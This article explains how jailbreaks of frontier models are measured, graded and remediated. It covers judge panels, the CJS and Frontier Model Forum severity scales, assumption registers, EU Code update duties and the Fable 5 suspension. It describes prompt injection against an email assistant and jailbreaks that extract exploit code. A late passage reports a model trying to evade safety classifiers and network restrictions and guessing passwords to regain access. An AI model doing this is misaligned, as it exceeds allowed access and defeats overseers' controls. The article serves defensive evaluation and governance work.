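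Testers often use another language model as a judge, since nobody can read hundreds of thousands of replies. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence warns that a single automated judge overcounts successful attacks. It tends to accept replies that begin by agreeing to help, even when the rest is harmless or vague. Franco therefore used two stages to test three Anthropic models. A fast automated scorer flagged apparent successes during the attacks. Five models from different vendors then reviewed each flagged reply, and at least four had to classify it as harmful.

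The share of flagged replies that this review confirmed ranged from 15.5 to 93.8 per cent, depending on the model and the type of attack, so a developer cannot correct its judge's results by reducing them all by the same proportion. Suppose a judge flags 60 successes in 100 attempts and a careful review confirms 33 of them. The interval for the success rate falls from 50–69 per cent to 25–43 per cent, and a report that seemed to meet a 50 per cent threshold no longer does.

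Adding judges does not help much if they have different standards. Franco previously used a panel of three, but one judge confirmed nearly everything, which by Franco's account reduced the rule to a single vote. The newer panel of five has one judge that is much stricter than the rest. It called only 20 per cent of the replies harmful, while the other four ranged from 58 to 67 per cent. Because that judge rarely agrees, confirming a jailbreak usually takes all four of the others.

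Five models can also make the same mistake, so an expert in the subject should check a random sample of the panel's decisions. The sample should include replies that the first scorer did not flag, because checking only flagged replies cannot reveal the successes that the scorer missed. A written list of what a harmful answer must contain makes these checks more consistent. For example, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores replies on certain subjects by their technical content, and 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for its bounty if it scores 70 per cent or above.

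### Where CVSS fits

CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, works well for the ordinary software around a model. It can also describe a model flaw with familiar security consequences, such as planted text that makes an agent reveal private files. Its base score combines how an attacker gets in with the resulting damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data.

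Even in these cases, CVSS doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. Under version 3.1, one grader might consider the email attack simple and score the flaw 7.5, or high, because anyone can send the email and it exposes private messages. Another could reasonably rate the attack's complexity as high, because it works only about one time in eight, for reasons outside the attacker's control. That lowers the score to 5.9, or medium.

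CVSS fits jailbreaks even less well. A model can explain how to make a weapon without any damage to the developer's systems or data, and the harm falls on people who have never used the product. The base score also doesn't measure how many harmful tasks a jailbreak unlocks, or whether the attacker could have done the same with a search engine.

The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on what the AI system can do. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's working systems than in a customer service chatbot. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, rather than by the technique alone.

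Security specialists have added other measures to CVSS, including estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability. Resilient Cyber expects that any score for jailbreaks will need similar additions. One alternative is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, an organisation that publishes free security guidance. It covers AI flaws more broadly and had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. Resilient Cyber recommends it as the best place for a jailbreak scale, but the article's author is one of the scoring system's founding members.

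### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, after the US government's suspension of Fable 5 had exposed the lack of a common standard. It drew up the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels:

- CJS-0: none, or informational
- CJS-1: low
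- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical.

Anthropic intends each severity level to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one, so misgrading a flaw by even one level could badly distort a company's priorities.

Graders score a jailbreak on four axes. The table combines Anthropic's draft with the earlier version of the criteria that Resilient Cyber quotes.

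| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different ones |
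| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to use it | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

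Capability gain concerns skill in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak could give an expert hacker valuable help but require expertise in prompting to use. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who must sort good answers from bad ones still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

Grading then follows these steps:

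1. Score capability gain, from 0 to 4. If it is 0, stop and record the jailbreak as CJS-0.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores. A table of bands converts the total into a provisional level.
3. Decide whether the level understates the danger. Graders may raise it but may not lower it.

Anthropic says a developer might raise a jailbreak's severity level if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough by itself, the developer won't have a fix soon, or the jailbreak could become much worse when combined with another unfixed flaw.

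Mitchell's *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, is CJS-0. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), Anthropic applies the four measures to jailbreaks that researchers report through its programme on HackerOne.

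Because the scores are added together, a jailbreak that gives a small capability gain but is broad, easy to use and well known could receive the same total as one that gives experts substantial help but is narrow and hard to find. Step 3 lets graders raise the second jailbreak's level, but not lower the first's.

The discoverability score can also change overnight. A technique that scores 0 because its reporter is keeping it secret will score higher once somebody posts it online, so staff need to date each grade and revisit it after the technique is published.

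### How Log4Shell changes level

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show that a jailbreak's severity level depends on the tools available at the time. Log4Shell, a critical flaw in the widely used open-source logging library Log4j, became public in December 2021.

In two of Anthropic's three examples, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and gets it to find this flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find it at the time, so the capability gain is large. If the technique worked only on this vulnerability, it would score 0 for breadth, which would lower the total. But Anthropic also lists a new critical vulnerability in widely used software as a reason to raise the final level.

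In the third example, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model with the same result. Every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so attackers no longer gain anything from the jailbreak. The capability gain is therefore 0, and the grader records CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

A grader therefore has to record the comparison as well as the score. An entry such as "no capability gain" is too vague for anyone else to check. If the entry is "Scanner X, version Y, found the same vulnerability on 3 July", a second person can repeat the test, and staff know what to reconsider if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

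### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. It closely resembles Anthropic's draft, but Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, could not confirm that Anthropic helped write it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

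The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. Its definitions are more specific in places:

- A capability gain of 3 means that the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as it would with no safeguards.
- A scope of 3 means that the technique works, without being redesigned, in at least two unrelated categories of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.
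- Ease of deployment is 0 if experts have to guide the model throughout and 3 if a novice can automate the attack with little effort.
- Ease of discovery is 0 if finding the technique takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure.

The most useful change is that capability gain limits how far the other scores can move the rating. This should stop a jailbreak of little value to attackers from getting a serious rating just because it is well known and easy to use. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak with a score of 0 may still be harmful, and that the developer should handle it under its usual policies and standard cybersecurity ratings.

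The email company would need those other methods because neither scale suits its flaw. Making an assistant forward someone's mail gives the attacker no new hacking skill, so a grader could reasonably score the capability gain as 0, even though the flaw exposes private messages. For this kind of report, the company should record the success rate, what the assistant can access and how many people could lose data. Biological jailbreaks also need their own scale, since these two scales cover only cyberattacks.

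### Choosing what to compare with

The Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic both measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives as one reason that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later. If the baseline were fixed at the tools of December 2021, graders would still rate finding Log4Shell as a critical capability, and staff would spend time on jailbreaks that reveal what any scanner can find.

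But a baseline that moves with each release can hide a gradual increase in danger. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 20 per cent faster than the last, and graders treat 20 per cent as a minor gain. After six releases the attack takes about a third of the original time, although graders have not rated any jailbreak as serious. Each developer can truthfully say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than one already on the market.

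The dispute over Fable 5 centered on a similar comparison. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the demonstrations that had alarmed the government. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accepts on this basis that the jailbreak was minor at most. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it by giving the same task to the same models. The comparison shows that the reported jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, though not that the less capable models were safe.

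Including other companies' jailbroken models in the baseline creates another problem. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5, so an attacker could cheaply use that model instead. If every developer counted such models as existing tools, the weakest safeguards on the market would lower the severity grades of everyone's flaws, and each company could wait for the others to fix their models first. It would be better to leave these models out, since their developers may soon fix them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, belong in the baseline because nobody can recall the copies.

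The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. A developer can use both a current baseline to decide which reports to handle first and a fixed-date baseline to rescore the same jailbreaks each year and see how much the total danger has grown. If scores against the current baseline stay low while those against the fixed one keep rising, the developer needs to revise its risk assessment, even though no single report would have prompted it to.

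### Who should decide the grade

Developers usually grade reports about their own products, often using private criteria. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this produces inconsistent results, because one company may treat as trivial a kind of flaw that another considers the most serious. They also think developers have a reason to understate severity, since companies like to announce that their models withstood outside testing and a universal jailbreak undermines that claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that companies dispute even FAR.AI's severity ratings and set the timetable for fixes on their own.

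The two men give no figures on how often grades are too low. But the conflict of interest is real, and outsiders cannot measure its effect because the criteria are private.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert in the field to apply them. Reporters who disagree with a grade could then appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval. Each such case would be counted in published totals, so a developer that regularly overruled experts would damage its reputation.

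There are good arguments for leaving developers some discretion. They can see whether attackers are already using a technique, which other safeguards would stop it and which customers are exposed. An outside expert may lack this information, and sharing dangerous outputs with more people is itself risky. Overly exact criteria may also encourage reporters to tailor their submissions to the highest reward. Discretion sometimes helps reporters too, since OpenAI may reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear fix.

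These arguments justify letting the developer make the first decision, but not keeping the criteria secret or refusing appeals. Anthropic's rule that judgement may only raise a level is a good compromise, since it lets staff respond to unusual dangers but stops them from explaining away a high score. However, it does not constrain the scores themselves, so a grader who wants a low result can set capability gain to 0, which ends the process. An appeal should therefore cover each axis score and the choice of baseline as well as the final level.

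Appeals need not add much work. Suppose 12 of the email company's 300 reports in three months lead to appeals, and each appeal takes an expert four hours. That is 48 hours, compared with 225 hours for the first readings. Very few companies will want to pay outsiders to review every report, but companies can afford to have them review the disputed ones.

Companies can also check their grading for bias by sending an outside expert a random sample of closed reports every few months, without the original grades. Honest mistakes should go in both directions about equally often. If the expert disagrees with 12 grades and rates 10 of those flaws as more serious than the company did, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce 10 or more such ratings out of 12 only about 2 per cent of the time.

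Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum may make grades easier to compare, but the companies being graded still control it. Resilient Cyber would prefer an organisation with broader membership, such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance, because people will doubt scores that companies maintain for their own products. Until such a body takes over, developers can at least publish the axis scores behind each grade once it is safe.

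## Revising the risk assessment after a finding

Staff can grade a flaw, fix it and close the report without noticing that the flaw disproves one of the company's assumptions about its whole system. The researcher's report showed that the email company was wrong to assume its assistant never obeys instructions in incoming mail. Other beliefs may depend on that assumption, such as the belief that strangers cannot make the assistant delete messages or change a calendar.

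### A register of claims and assumptions

An assumption register lists each safety claim with the assumptions behind it and the evidence that would overturn it. Staff can use it to look up what else a finding affects. Here is part of an illustrative register for the email company, with the last column filled in after the researcher's report.

| Safety claim | Assumption | Evidence that would overturn it | Status after the report |
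|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers cannot obtain users' mail through the assistant | The assistant does not obey text in incoming messages | A repeatable test in which planted text makes it send mail | False |
| Strangers cannot delete mail or change calendars | The same | The same, for deleting or editing | Unproven; test this week |
| Staff would notice a leak within a day | Forwarding mail to a new address sets off an alert | A test leak that causes no alert | Unproven; check the alerts from the staff's own tests |
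| A new model version is as safe as the last | Tests before each change would reveal a new weakness | A flaw in the current version that the previous one lacks | Probably false |

The last row could matter most in the long run, because the earlier comparison of model versions suggests that the company's release tests missed a new weakness and could miss the next one.

The third column is the hardest to write. Each entry should describe something a particular person could observe. "Signs of a safety problem" is too vague, because nobody can tell when it has happened. Staff should write the entries before any finding arrives, when they have no reason to explain the evidence away. Each entry also needs an owner and the date of the last check.

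Some developers already publish their reasoning in a form suited to a register. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic builds its argument from eight numbered claims and then lists limitations. The first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that those capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. A developer could turn such a list into a register by adding the observation that would confirm each limitation.

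Assumptions can also expire without anyone reporting a flaw. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks, on the assumption that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI research. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that model beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so the set can no longer show that the model is below the company's risk threshold. Anthropic still concludes that the model is below it, but now relies on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research is moving. Anthropic (2026) had acknowledged in February that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Because the evidence became weaker while the conclusion stayed the same, the change would appear in a register but not in a list of conclusions.

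When a finding arrives, the company can use the register as follows:

1. Identify the assumption that the finding contradicts.
2. Mark every other claim that relies on it as unproven.
3. Run the successful attacks against the remaining safeguards to see which of them also fail.
4. Estimate the risk again, as a range.
5. Compare the range with the limit the company set beforehand. If the risk is too high, restrict the feature while the team works on a fix.
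6. Save the new assessment with a version number, a date and the reason for the change.

### Estimating the risk again

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse its model. It believes that 1 per cent get past the safeguards and that monitoring misses 20 per cent of those. Then an outside report shows that a new technique works 10 per cent of the time.

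| | Bypass rate | Missed by monitoring | Bypasses a year | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 1% | 20% | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| After the report | 10% | 20% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| If the technique also weakens monitoring | 10% | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Unseen bypasses matter most here because nobody can respond to them. Staff who updated only the bypass rate would expect 20 unseen bypasses a year. If the technique also hides harmful requests from the monitoring system, the true figure is 50, or 25 times the original estimate. Staff would also see only 50 bypasses instead of 80, so a manager who watched only the number of alarms would mistake a worse situation for a better one.

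The figure of 50 applies only if every attacker uses the new technique. If only one in ten does, the 100 attempts with the technique produce 5 unseen bypasses and the other 900 produce about 2, for a total of about 7. The total rises towards 50 as the technique spreads. The company should therefore repeat the estimate when somebody publishes the method, even if its own product has not changed.

### Safeguards that fail together

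The chance that two safeguards both fail is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

People often put the second safeguard's ordinary failure rate into this formula, which is correct only if the two safeguards fail independently. If each misses 10 per cent of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, 1 per cent of attacks get past both. If they miss the same attacks, 10 per cent get past both, and the second safeguard adds no protection.

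Some safeguards depend on each other by design. Anthropic screens Opus 5's traffic for harmful cyber use in two stages. A probe examines the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works) and passes anything it flags to a second classifier, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. This can reduce false alarms, but the second classifier cannot catch an attack that the probe missed. If the probe missed 5 per cent of attacks and the second classifier wrongly cleared 10 per cent of the rest, 14.5 per cent would get through. Multiplying the two rates, as if the stages were independent barriers, would wrongly give 0.5 per cent.

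Safeguards can also share blind spots because they learn from the same examples. In October 2024 Anthropic described plans for four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and jailbreak detection with a rapid response. It intended to update the classifiers with data from monitoring, its bug bounty and tests by people playing the attacker. This should make the classifiers stronger against known attacks. But an attack that none of these sources had found would be missing from the training data, and both the classifiers and the monitoring might let it through.

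The developer can correct this by testing the second safeguard on the attacks that got past the first. If it runs 40 of these attacks through its monitoring and 20 go unnoticed, monitoring misses between about 35 and 65 per cent of bypasses that use this technique. For this technique, that range replaces the 20 per cent miss rate measured on older attacks.

### How uncertain the figures are

A developer can test bypass rates and miss rates, but it can only guess the number of serious attempts because it counts only those it notices. If there are between 300 and 3,000 attempts a year, with a bypass rate between 5 and 20 per cent and a miss rate between 35 and 65 per cent, multiplying the lowest values gives about 5 unseen bypasses a year, and multiplying the highest gives 390.

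The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If they vary independently, and each range is a 95 per cent interval on a logarithmic scale, the result probably lies between about 11 and 180. This range may be too narrow, because a technique that is unusually good at beating the classifier may also be unusually good at evading monitoring.

A range this wide is still useful if the company has set a limit. If the limit is 5 unseen bypasses a year, the whole probable range is above it and the company can act at once. If the limit is 50, the company needs better figures, starting with the number of attempts, which is the most uncertain input. Meanwhile, it can restrict the feature as a precaution.

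### When the EU's Code of Practice requires an update

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter sets out how signatories should monitor their models and when they must revise their Model Reports, the documents in which they justify releasing a model. The AI Office, an EU body, assesses compliance. The table gives the main provisions on outside evidence in the July 2025 text.

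| Measure | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | Assess risks continuously, and repeat the full assessment when Measure 7.6 calls for an updated report |
| 1.3 | Review its whole safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think it has become inadequate |
| 2.1 | Consider incidents, near misses and information from the AI Office, its scientific panel and endorsed bodies when identifying risks |
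| 3.5 | Monitor the model after release and give independent evaluators free access to it |
| 4.2 | If a risk is no longer acceptable, add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess it again |
| 7.2 | Explain why the risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold |
| 7.6 | Update the Model Report if there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this reasoning |
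| 7.7 | Give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of its confirmation |
| 9.1 | Look for serious incidents in sources such as media reports and research papers, and tell outsiders how to report them |

Measure 3.5 suggests monitoring methods such as bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and searches of public forums and known malware. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and generally may not delay publication of those evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

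Measure 7.6 gives five examples of grounds for an update:

- One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred.
- The model's capabilities or behaviour have changed materially, or will.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the tests, greatly improve testing methods or suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

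An incident at another company or a research paper showing that a test is unreliable can require a developer to update its risk assessment. A single flaw report requires an update only if it undermines the developer's reasons for accepting the risk.

In effect, Measure 7.2 requires the third column of an assumption register. A developer that had listed "a bypass rate above 3 per cent" as a condition would clearly have to update its report after finding a rate of 10 per cent, but if it had written "a major loss of safeguard effectiveness", it could argue about whether an update was required. The wording of the conditions therefore largely determines how much discretion the developer has later.

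The Code also sets no fixed number of days for completing an update, which developers should do "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it. The five-day limit in Measure 7.7 starts only when the update has the necessary internal approvals, so a slow approval process delays its start. If a developer deliberately changes a model, however, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

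Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and permitted actions have not changed. That exception makes little sense for safeguards, because attackers can find new techniques while the model stays the same. In that case, only the "materially undermined" test would require the developer to act.

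Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that accounts for possible bypasses of safeguards and for how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer whose last estimate of the bypass rate was off by a factor of ten should therefore allow a wider margin in the next one.

### What company policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on all publicly available models, including how well their safeguards work. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis in two cases:

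- It releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

Both cases concern new models. If an outsider shows that the safeguards on an existing model are much weaker than Anthropic thought, the policy does not require a special update. A Risk Report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a finding made just after that date might not appear in a report for almost seven months. Anthropic can choose to publish sooner or to mention recent events in a report. It also decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or more risky.

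The EU Code is stricter on this point because new evidence about an existing model can require an update. Anthropic handles the Code in a separate compliance framework, so its voluntary policy does not include all its commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), welcomes the added transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still largely depend on what the company chooses to say about itself.

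A reader can compare other frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, by asking the same questions of each current version:

- Can new evidence about an existing model require a reassessment, or only the arrival of a new model?
- Does an incident at another developer count?
- Who decides whether evidence is significant, and does anyone outside learn of a decision not to reassess?
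- What is the longest possible wait between a finding and a published revision?

### How Anthropic's rating changed from "very low" to "low"

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment as "very low" in the Claude Opus 5 system card, though higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, rated the risk as "low". Anthropic wrote that its assessment "remains" low, as set out in the August Risk Report, so the rating changed before Opus 5.5. The difference between the two cards therefore does not by itself show that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous.

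Anthropic said in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, that the new rating reflects "increased uncertainty" after recent disclosures of incidents involving the behaviour of models in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither September summary names an outside finding as a reason for the change, and the one that mentions the incidents does not say who discovered them. Both summaries cite external testing only to support Anthropic's conclusions about automated AI research.

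In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. An early version of the model once tried to log back in to a service by guessing common passwords. Anthropic did not consider such actions a significant risk, because the model was trying to complete its task. By September the company was less sure of its overall assessment, although it did not claim to have measured a higher rate of harm.

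This was a sound response, because an incident that does little damage can still show that earlier evidence was less reliable than it seemed. A company that considers only the harm done would leave its rating unchanged in such a case.

The summaries give no numbers for either rating, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or grown tenfold. The EU Code also permits ratings in words alone. A developer could explain a change in rating better by saying which of its numbered claims had weakened and by roughly how much.

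Anthropic has since also broadened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later published an outside review of the August assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. This let them check the company's reasoning but not gather new evidence about the models.

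A clearer but smaller example of comments leading to a revised requirement comes from Anthropic's policy, which sets a threshold for AI systems that double the rate of AI progress. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that the wording could mean either faster growth in what AI systems can do or more productive researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic specified the first meaning and published its reason.

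### Common failures

Companies often assess each report separately. Suppose an assessment puts the bypass rate at 1 per cent, and five people each report one success in 20 attempts. Each report is unremarkable alone, because at that rate about 18 per cent of people who tried 20 times would succeed at least once. Together, the reports show 5 successes in 100 attempts, and a 1 per cent bypass rate would produce at least 5 only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

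However, people seldom report attacks that fail. Even if the 1 per cent figure is right, about five out of 27 people making 20 attempts each would succeed at least once. The company should therefore group reports by the assumption they challenge, then run its own test with a fixed number of attempts. Grouping also helps staff notice when several flaws they graded as minor contradict the same claim.

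Another common failure is to revise the assessment only when a new model comes out. In the earlier example, a developer that learned of the new technique and waited six months could have 25 undetected bypasses in that time, while its published assessment implied one. A launch is also a poor time to reassess risk, because the assessors know that a higher rating could delay the release. The developer can avoid both problems by deciding in advance what will trigger a review, such as a false assumption in the register, an attack that monitoring missed, or an estimate that has tripled.

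Moving a threshold to fit the finding is the hardest failure to detect, because a developer can have good reasons to change a threshold and an outsider may be unable to tell them from convenient ones. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic itself disclosed the missed deadline and argued, plausibly, that the shorter interval produced rushed work, but the change also made the requirement easier to meet.

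Changing a capability threshold can have larger effects. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help state programmes with moderate resources to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic last revised this threshold in May 2026, to match the threat more closely. A model could give a state programme substantial help without being able to replace such a specialist, so a model judged not to cross the current threshold, as Opus 5 was, might still have crossed the one from 2025.

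Anthropic tries not to make the safety goals in its published roadmap less ambitious simply because it failed to meet them. This is a good rule, and developers could also apply it to risk thresholds. Anthropic already requires its board to approve changes to the policy and publishes a log of those changes. A developer that changes a threshold should also publish its current models' results under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see whether the change altered any conclusion.

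## Choosing a fix and checking that it works

A company can use its revised risk assessment to work out how much a fix has to achieve. The email company estimated that attackers could cause 24 leaks a day. If it will accept one a day, the fix must stop about 96 per cent of the attacks that now succeed. The company also has to decide how soon it needs protection and how much inconvenience its users should bear.

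The ratings in this table are rules of thumb.

| Fix | Speed | What it stops | Cost to legitimate users | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend a feature or model | Minutes to hours | Every attack that uses it | High, since everyone loses it | Ends with the suspension |
| Ban accounts | Minutes to days | Attackers the company has identified | Low if the bans are correct | Poor, since attackers open new accounts |
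| Add a filter or classifier | Hours for a simple rule, weeks for a good classifier | Attacks that resemble known ones | False alarms | Moderate, since attackers look for ways round it |
| Retrain the model | Weeks to months | Often a wider range of attacks, in every product that uses the model | The model may refuse harmless requests or get worse at other tasks | Moderate; a later version may lose the improvement |
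| Limit what an agent may access | Hours to weeks | Any attack that needs the removed access | Extra clicks or lost convenience | Good until someone restores the access |
| Redesign the system | Months | A whole class of attacks | Often low, but the developer pays heavily | Best, though a new design can have new flaws |

Some of these fixes depend on earlier decisions. For example, a company can ban attackers only if it has kept the records that identify them. Anthropic keeps customer data from Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and admits that this policy has real drawbacks with customers (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*).

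How much a filter inconveniences users depends on what happens after it flags something. The email assistant asks the user before acting on a flagged message. Fable 5 passes a flagged request to a less capable model, so a false alarm usually results in a weaker answer rather than no answer.

Limiting an agent's access is often the best choice because it works even if nobody recognises the attack. For example, if an assistant has no permission to delete mail, an attacker cannot trick it into doing so.

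### Why a quick fix often comes first

Staff can block the exact text of a reported attack within an hour, but attackers can reword it. A fix that covers the rewordings takes longer because staff have to find out why the attack works, collect examples, build the fix and test it. The quick fix protects users in the meantime, but it also removes the sense of urgency, so the company should keep the report open until the broader fix passes its tests.

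A quick fix can also be too broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it could not yet reliably separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85 per cent in testing. Anthropic also checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content, but gives no figure for this. Readers need that figure as well to judge the change, because a classifier can reduce false alarms by missing more attacks.

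Blocking more than necessary gives some protection against jailbreaks too. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score from 75 to 50. The request gets through if the developer blocks only scores above 60. Lowering the threshold to 30 stops it, but also blocks many harmless requests that score between 30 and 60. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked scores a safety margin.

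### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 an outside report by Amazon researchers led to the suspension of a leading AI model. The US government, Anthropic and Amazon were all involved in what followed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners |
| 11–12 June | Amazon warns US officials that its researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
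| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models for everyone |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the department |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon's researchers used prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

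The government's order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government believed the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. An official also told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

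Some officials blamed Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 at all. They complained that the company had not waited for the government to set up a clearinghouse that could have approved the release, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and agreed to its release.

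The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites officials who said they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position said it had 90 minutes. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic disputed this and said the White House had never raised it with the company.

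On the day of the order, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It disagreed that such a finding justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by the US and UK governments, private organisations and its own staff.

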